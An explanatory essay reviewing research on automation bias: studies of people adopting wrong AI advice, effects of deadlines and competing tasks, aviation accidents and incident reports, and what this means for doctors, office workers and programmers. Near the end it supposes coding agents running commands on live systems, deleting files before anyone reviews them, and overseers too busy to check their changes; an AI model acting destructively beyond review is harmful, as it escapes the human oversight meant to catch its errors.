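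The more serious limitation is how often the AI was wrong. For comparison, when students consulted ChatGPT freely in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, its final recommendation was wrong in a third of the trials the researchers could score. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered all but the hardest film question correctly, but they did not test whether people defer as much to an AI that is usually right.

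### Doctors who saw the AI's sources

An experiment with doctors comes closer to ordinary use. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

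Physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice, but it fell in the cases where the advice was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions (12.5%). Physicians were wrong in 44 of these 92 cases (48%) before they saw the advice and in 61 (66%) afterward, because they abandoned 17 right answers and corrected none of their wrong ones.

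The automation-induced error is about 18 points, with a rough interval of 12 to 28 that ignores differences between physicians. It is unlikely that physicians were simply changing their minds on their own, because they changed a right answer in only 6 of 473 cases when CORA agreed with it.

| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Not correct without AI | Not correct with faulty AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
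| Reasoning questions | About half the time | 54.2% | 68.5% | 14.3 points |
| Film details, no payment | Almost always | 72.5% | 90.8% | 18.3 points |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 47.8% | 66.3% | 18.5 points |

The three differences are similar, but the tasks vary too much for that similarity to mean anything precise. All three differences are clearly above zero with no competing task, so automation bias does not require one.

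Skipped checks can't fully explain the physicians' mistakes, because the experiment required them to assess the sources. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. A citation can therefore mislead a person who checks it, even if it makes the answer quicker to check. The ratings may also be partly a result of physicians coming to believe CORA's answer first, which might have led them to read its sources more generously.

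Answering before they saw the AI's advice may have protected these physicians from its errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes experiments by Agudo and colleagues in which people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Participants agreed with wrong AI assessments more often when they saw the assessment before forming their own view. Most people who consult a chatbot don't write down their own answer first, so they may lack this protection.

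Some medical trials report much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2%. Both figures are shares of all observations, most of which could not show such harm if the AI was usually right. Similarly, the 17 right answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice from CORA are only 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The share of all decisions is more useful for judging whether a system does more good than harm, while the share of those cases better shows how people respond when it fails.

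### Adding a deadline

Shaw and Nave also tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on wrong advice. They randomly assigned 228 of 485 people to answer each reasoning question within 30 seconds, while the others had unlimited time. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot, which provides a baseline.

| | No deadline | 30-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
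| Consulted the chatbot when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People did worse on the questions with a deadline, but they relied on wrong advice about as much as they did without one. If anything, they used correct advice less, although some may have run out of time.

In a combined analysis of the three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without AI and by 11.3 points with faulty AI. The automation-induced error was therefore about 2 points smaller under time pressure, so the extra mistakes were not due to the aid. However, the error had limited room to grow, because people who used the chatbot regularly were right only 20% of the time with faulty AI even without a deadline, and 12% with one.

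Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased cognitive surrender (p = 0.044). This result comes from comparing people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and found the right answer. Under time pressure, the share who rejected the advice and answered correctly fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, but the share who rejected it and still answered incorrectly rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share who followed the advice therefore rose by only about 4 points. The deadline mainly left people who resisted the chatbot with too little time to work out the answer.

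In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a deadline on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without AI and again two weeks later with an AI estimate, which was very accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown, and the experimenters randomized whether the experts started with or without it.

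The experimenters counted a case of automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold for a DNA test, but the expert then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. With so few cases, the countdown could still have raised or lowered the rate by about 4 points. The 7% is also an imprecise measure of automation-induced error, because estimates by eye vary and some would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any AI.

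The experts gave the AI more weight when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the mistakes more severe, because the average error in cases of automation bias rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. This conclusion is much less secure, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and a rough interval for the change runs from a 4-point decrease to a 21-point increase.

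Other findings on time pressure also conflict. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, cites research in which people were more likely to accept AI recommendations when they had more time to decide. But according to Romeo and Conti, a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues found that people's answers moved closer to a suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it. People resisted suggestions better in a spatial reasoning task than when estimating counts.

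These findings may conflict because a deadline leaves people less time to check advice but also less time to read it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by You and colleagues in which people took less advice when it took more effort to process. An expert can read a single number on the screen almost instantly, so a countdown mainly reduces the time for checking it. Opening a chat and reading an explanation takes up much of a 30-second limit, which may be why people under time pressure used the chatbot slightly less.

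### The lack of experiments with a second task

Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 assigned load at random and reported people's errors when AI advice was wrong: Shaw and Nave's deadline experiment and one by Rosbach and colleagues. Others may exist, but they are hard to find. Neither of these two gave people a second task, a number to remember while they decided, or several AI outputs to oversee at once.

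A deadline is a poor substitute for a second task because a person with 30 seconds to answer can still give the question their full attention. Someone who is also listening to a colleague may have plenty of time but keep getting distracted. The luggage-screening experiment by Phillips and Madhavan is closer to what is needed because it included a second task, which made little difference to how often students agreed with a poor aid. However, the aid gave no explanations, so the experiment could not test whether a distracted person might struggle to follow them.

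In *Offloading Score* (2026), 40 people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, 20 with a one-hour limit and 20 with a four-hour limit. The study was designed to validate a measure of reliance on AI. The researchers took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and treated higher scores under the one-hour limit as a sign that the measure worked. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance. The study also did not measure whether people accepted faulty code, so it cannot show whether time pressure leads to more automation-induced errors.

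In a trial now under way, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, Yunshu Cao (2026) plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight reasoning tasks each, with AI recommendations. Each task will be easy or difficult, and the recommendation right or wrong. This should show whether wrong recommendations reduce accuracy more than right ones do on harder tasks. But the registered design has no condition without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong recommendations from the help given by right ones. Harder questions also usually take more work to check, so the effects of workload and verification complexity would be mixed together.

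### What the 2025 review adds

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias in work with AI, published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. On attention, they repeat the 2017 review's conclusion that cognitive load matters more than multitasking itself. They list high workload, time pressure and task complexity among the conditions that increase reliance on AI.

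The review provides limited new evidence for that part of its conclusions. In most of the 35 experiments, people judged finished recommendations on matters such as heart traces, loans or job applicants, with no sign of a competing task. A few kept people busy, for example by having them manage simulated uncrewed vehicles or steer while monitoring a system. Romeo and Conti also treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so their review can't show whether competing tasks matter more for one than for the other.

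Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants using an AI dashboard. Those who checked the information more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not. Checking was only correlated with better choices, and careful people may also be better at judging applicants.

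An AI's explanations do not reliably make its advice easier to check. Romeo and Conti describe a 1,403-person experiment by Cecil and colleagues in which complex explanations added to the load and made the information harder to process. In a study of 220 psychiatrists, Jacobs and colleagues found that explanations containing little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 people, suggests that a higher load can reduce reliance on wrong advice. Some participants had to do something before they could use the AI's advice, such as making their own decision or waiting for the advice to appear. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received it with an explanation, although they found the procedure more demanding and liked it less. Effort spent on the decision itself apparently protects against automation bias,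 so not every extra load increases it. An experiment on competing tasks would need to measure how much effort people put into evaluating the AI's answer, as well as how busy they feel.

Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience and knowledge of the subject offer the most protection. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians by Kücking and colleagues, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI assessments of wounds. In the pathology experiment, the weight that experts gave the AI also fell with experience, by about 0.06 with each step up, or 0.18 between those with less than 5 years and those with more than 15.

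But experienced people may reject good advice as well as bad. The review includes three sets of experiments, one of them with 124 police officers, in which researchers found no general automation bias. Participants mostly accepted recommendations that matched their existing beliefs. An expert who does this will resist wrong advice that looks wrong, but will be no better protected against wrong advice that confirms their own mistake.

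## Whether automated assistants are mostly used amid several tasks

Some critics argue that the laboratory findings have little to do with everyday life. Their objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation-induced errors occur only when workload is high.
2. Everyday use of automated assistants puts people under a low workload.
3. Therefore the findings do not carry over to everyday use.

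The usual reply is:

1. Automation-induced errors occur only when other tasks compete for attention.
2. People who work with automation nearly always have other tasks.
3. Therefore the findings do carry over, and the people who watched gauges and did nothing else are the special case.

The objection is about workload and the reply is about the number of tasks, so the reply can fail to answer the objection. For example, a receptionist who watches a door camera while sorting a little mail has two tasks but a light workload, so the second premises of both arguments are true of this receptionist.

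The reply also doesn't show that competing tasks make the errors likely, which its conclusion requires. Its first premise is only that the errors don't occur without competing tasks. In the 1993 flight simulator, people with three tasks still monitored well when the automation's reliability varied. So even if every operator were busy all day, it would follow only that the errors are possible. The conclusion also depends on real automation behaving like the routine with constant reliability, which is plausible because most real systems work the same way for months.

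In the prescribing experiment and the recent studies of AI advice, people made automation-induced errors with no competing task. This undermines the first premise of both arguments, which is enough to defeat the objection whether or not the reply succeeds. How often people use automation amid other tasks still matters, because monitoring errors, at least, seem to be more common then.

### Two flights with a distracted crew

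Molloy and Parasuraman, who ran the 1996 single-failure experiment, say single-task monitoring is rare in the cockpit. They point to crews, including those of Eastern Air Lines 401 and China Airlines 006, who became absorbed in another problem while the autopilot flew the aircraft.

*Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes the crash of Eastern 401 on the night of December 29, 1972. As the plane approached Miami, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer, who had been flying by hand, to engage the autopilot. For about four minutes the first officer tried to fix the jammed light fitting while the captain helped and gave orders. The flight engineer went below the cockpit floor to look at the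 wheel, and an airline mechanic who had been in a spare seat later joined him. Nobody was watching the altimeter as the plane descended into the Everglades. The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two more died later of their injuries.

The autopilot was working, but the NTSB thought the captain might have switched off its altitude hold by pressing on the control column while turning to speak to the flight engineer. The autopilot kept steadying the nose but no longer held the aircraft at 2,000 feet. One or both pilots then reduced power, probably to control speed, and the aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet too low, but nobody mentioned it, and the aircraft crashed 94 seconds later.

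This closely fits the attention account of the 1993 results. The NTSB had described the mechanism twenty years earlier, when it warned that crews supervise a flight less as "other more pressing tasks in the cockpit attract attention" and they rely too much on automatic equipment. The autopilot also made the distraction possible, because a first officer flying by hand would have had to look at the instruments and probably could not have spent four minutes on a light fitting.

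However, the extra task did not have to occupy the whole crew. Four people were in or just below the cockpit, and the problem was two burned-out bulbs. The NTSB said that good practice and company training required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times, and that the captain had failed to make sure anyone did. Single-task monitoring may be rare in cockpits, but airlines were already trying to have one pilot do something close to it.

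China Airlines 006 is a less clear example of a competing task. On February 19, 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot, which could not use the rudder as the situation required, compensated for the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further and further left. The captain, who was watching the airspeed fall, left the autopilot on for 3 minutes 40 seconds. By the time he switched it off, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control, and two people were seriously injured.

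The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. But the flight engineer was the one trying to restart the engine. The captain's job was to look after the flight, which included the airspeed that absorbed him, and the instrument that showed the roll was directly beside the airspeed indicator. He could be described as having two tasks, or as having one demanding task and attending to only part of it. People in the 1997 experiment made a similar mistake when they missed shifted pointers superimposed on their tracking display.

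Fatigue and boredom are rival explanations. The flight had lasted about ten hours, and it was past two in the morning in Taiwan. The NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support monotony, boredom or fatigue as causes, partly because the captain had been alert to the engine trouble as it developed. But someone can be alert to an engine failure and still be too tired to scan every instrument, so the captain's alertness does not entirely rule out these explanations.

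Both flights also suggest that extra tasks and automation problems can arise together, which would support the reply. On China Airlines 006, the dead engine both distracted the captain and pushed the autopilot towards its limits. On Eastern 401, the search for the fault may itself have caused the bump that switched off the altitude hold. Most of the experiments leave out this link, because the experimenters chose when the automation failed in the simulator, regardless of what the person was doing. If the two tend to occur together, crews may be busy when automation problems arise even if they spend most of a flight with little to do. Two crashes are too few to show how common this is.

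### What pilots report about smaller incidents

Accidents are few, and investigators single out the dramatic ones. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects many more cases, because pilots use it to report their own mistakes in confidence. Jones and Endsley classified the errors of awareness in 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992, according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task.

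This supports the reply, though the classification may overstate how much. Jones and Endsley listed distraction, poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation as separate reasons. The crew of Eastern 401 were distracted, but they were also relying on the autopilot to hold their altitude. An analyst who files such a case under distraction leaves it out of the count for over-reliance, even though the crew relied on the automation just as much.

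Mosier, Skitka and Korte (1994), however, analysed incident reports and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where they suspected over-reliance on automation. Most incidents occurred in cruise, when the crew's main job was monitoring. If crews rely too much on automation when they have least to do, competing tasks can hardly be the only cause.

The 77% figure adds little on its own. An analyst is likely to suspect over-reliance because a crew failed to notice something, so a high figure is almost guaranteed. The concentration of incidents in cruise is more informative, but it does not show that the crews were only monitoring, because cruise is when pilots catch up on paperwork, look through charts and talk to the cabin. Cruise also takes up most of a long flight, so most incidents could occur then even if the risk per minute were lower than in a descent.

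Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, found nearly the opposite pattern in 200 reports from 1992 to 1996. In 76% of them, the monitoring error began while the aircraft was climbing, about to descend, descending or approaching to land. If these phases take up 40% of an average flight, the rate of errors per minute would be nearly five times as high in them as in the rest of the flight (0.76/0.40 divided by 0.24/0.60).

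Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Sumwalt and colleagues included any failure to monitor the aircraft, and only 64 of their 200 reports involved a failure to monitor the automation. Their busy phases also include the level flight between receiving permission to descend and starting down. In one such case, the crew had programmed the descent but the aircraft did not begin it, and another analyst might have classified that incident as cruise. Crews also have more altitudes to miss during climbs and descents, so errors could cluster there even if pilots monitored equally well throughout the flight.

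Sumwalt and colleagues also counted the other flight tasks that crews said they were doing just before or during the error.

| Other flight tasks the crew reported | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Two or more | 60% |
| One | 28% |
| None | 12% |

They were surprised that 40% of crews reported at most one other task, and concluded that monitoring errors are not limited to busy periods. That conclusion is reasonable for workload but less convincing for the number of tasks, because a crew that is monitoring and doing one other task already has two. Only the 12% with no other flight task look like single-task cases.

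Even that figure is uncertain, because pilots wrote the reports afterward and may have left out routine tasks. The count would also miss activities that were not flight tasks, such as a conversation about football. On the other hand, the researchers counted tasks for the whole crew, which could overstate how many each pilot had. Two tasks could mean that each pilot had one, or that one pilot had both while the other was free to monitor. Sumwalt and colleagues warn that their reports are not a representative sample, so the 12% cannot be applied to flying in general.

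The most common single distraction was programming the flight computer, which crews mentioned in 52 reports and had some difficulty with in 36 of them. The computer is meant to reduce the crew's work, but programming it takes their eyes off the instruments. One pilot described being "so engrossed" in the entries that an altitude deviation went unnoticed. Automation can therefore add a competing task, which makes it harder to treat the number of tasks as a fixed feature of the job.

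The incident reports make the reply's second premise believable for aviation, because crews usually had something else to do when they stopped monitoring. But none of these analyses can show that the other tasks caused the errors, because nobody recorded what crews were doing on the thousands of flights where they monitored well. If 88% of ordinary flying also involves at least one other task, we would expect the figures in the table even if the other tasks had no effect.

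### Experiments with pilots and controllers

The realism objection can also be raised about the participants. Most people in the gauge experiments were students with no flying experience, and professionals might monitor better because they know how serious a failure can be.

Several researchers have tested professionals on more realistic work. Singh and colleagues (1998) found that pilots also monitored automation poorly. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that general aviation pilots in a flight simulator caught fewer engine problems with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. The pilots were flying in both conditions, so the extra misses count as automation-induced errors.

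Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An automated aid predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict when they worked without it.

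Thackray and Touchstone found no clear loss of detection with a similar kind of aid in 1989. Their students only monitored traffic, while the controllers had the additional work of managing it, but the number of tasks may not explain the different results. The two experiments also differed in the participants, the traffic, the aid and probably the warnings people received, and the 1989 study could have missed a large effect. The controllers' result does show that experienced professionals can make automation-induced errors, even in the job they do every day.

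Experiments with professionals do not always test them on tasks that resemble their work. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on a target. They could hand the sorting to an automated system of varying reliability. Among students, use of the automation rose from 35% under normal conditions to 50% under high workload, but it did not fall after the automation failed. When Riley tested pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

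Riley also measured how many people used the automation, but usage is a poor measure of their errors because a busy person may turn on an unreliable aid and still check its output.

These studies are evidence against the claim that only novices are affected. They provide little evidence about the reply's first premise, because the professionals in them still had other duties. To test that premise, a researcher would have to have qualified pilots only monitor, for long enough and with few enough failures to resemble a night flight over the Pacific. The car simulator studies come closest, although their drivers were not professionals.

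### Office workers, doctors, programmers and people at home

The reply's second premise, that people mostly use assistants amid several tasks, is mostly untested for AI assistants. A chat log records what a person typed and when, but not whether they were also in a meeting or caring for a child. A two-minute pause before the next message could be careful checking or a phone call. Surveys that ask what people use AI for have the same limitation, because someone who answers "writing emails" may or may not have been doing other tasks at the same time. Studies that record both the competing tasks and the errors people make with an AI assistant are hard to find.

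What can be done is to compare common settings with the experiments they most resemble.

| Setting | Closest experiment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| One question to a chatbot at home | Reasoning questions with faulty AI advice | The AI was wrong about half the time, and the user had no stake in most answers |
| A doctor prescribing on a busy ward | Prescribing with faulty alerts and an interruption | The students had one patient at a time and no deadline |
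| An office worker moving between email, meetings and a chatbot | Luggage screening with a second task | The aid gave a verdict without reasons |
| A programmer overseeing several AI agents | Monitoring several automated displays under high and low workload | Code takes much longer to check than a display |

Hospital work is the best measured, though mainly for interruptions. Emergency physicians are interrupted 9.7 times an hour on average. If interruptions came at random at that rate, about 36% of the simple cases in the prescribing experiment and 58% of the complex ones would be interrupted at least once. So even in an emergency department, a doctor would often finish a short decision without interruption.

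This calculation is rough, because interruptions probably cluster and a doctor who is not being interrupted may still be listening to a monitor or thinking about the patient in the next room. It still suggests that a busy job is not necessarily a multi-task condition. In the 1993 simulator, steering and the gauges competed for attention every few seconds. A doctor who handles thirty matters in a morning might give each one full attention for three minutes, which would be closer to a single-task condition.

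The same goes for office work. Someone who answers an email, joins a call and then reads a chatbot's summary of a contract has done three tasks one after another. The summary is still there after the call, but frequent switching could do harm if people hurry or forget what they meant to check. A hurried worker is in much the same position as the people who had 30 seconds for each reasoning question. Reading the summary during the call is real multi-tasking, and the experiments on AI advice provide little evidence about it.

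Programmers are the group most likely to work under conditions like those of the older experiments. Many now use coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code for long stretches without supervision, and a programmer can run several at once. Suppose a programmer oversees four agents, each of which finishes a change every 20 minutes, and a proper review takes 10 minutes. Every 20 minutes, the agents then produce 40 minutes of reviewing. The programmer's only duty is to oversee the agents, but whether that counts as one task or four hardly matters, because the workload alone would force the programmer to let some changes through unread.

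With a single agent, the programmer has ten spare minutes in every 20, but few people will sit and watch it. They will probably start a second agent or turn to something else, much as drivers looked at billboards once the car was steering. In that case, the automation turns a single-task job into a multi-task one, and the objection's premise that everyday use is low-load would be true only of the first few minutes.

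Whether the agent acts before anyone reviews its work also matters. If it proposes a change and waits, the programmer can take as long as necessary to judge the finished answer. But an agent running commands on a live system can delete a file while the programmer is reading another agent's work, which makes the task more like watching gauges for a brief failure. People who monitored several automated displays caught fewer failures under high workload. The same would probably happen with agents, though experiments measuring this are hard to find.

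A tenant asking a chatbot about a lease is at the other extreme. The reply is weakest here because many people who ask such questions are probably doing nothing else at the time, although there seems to be no good estimate of how many. But the reply is also least needed here, because a faulty chatbot misled people whose only task was answering reasoning questions, and one could also mislead a tenant who is doing nothing else.
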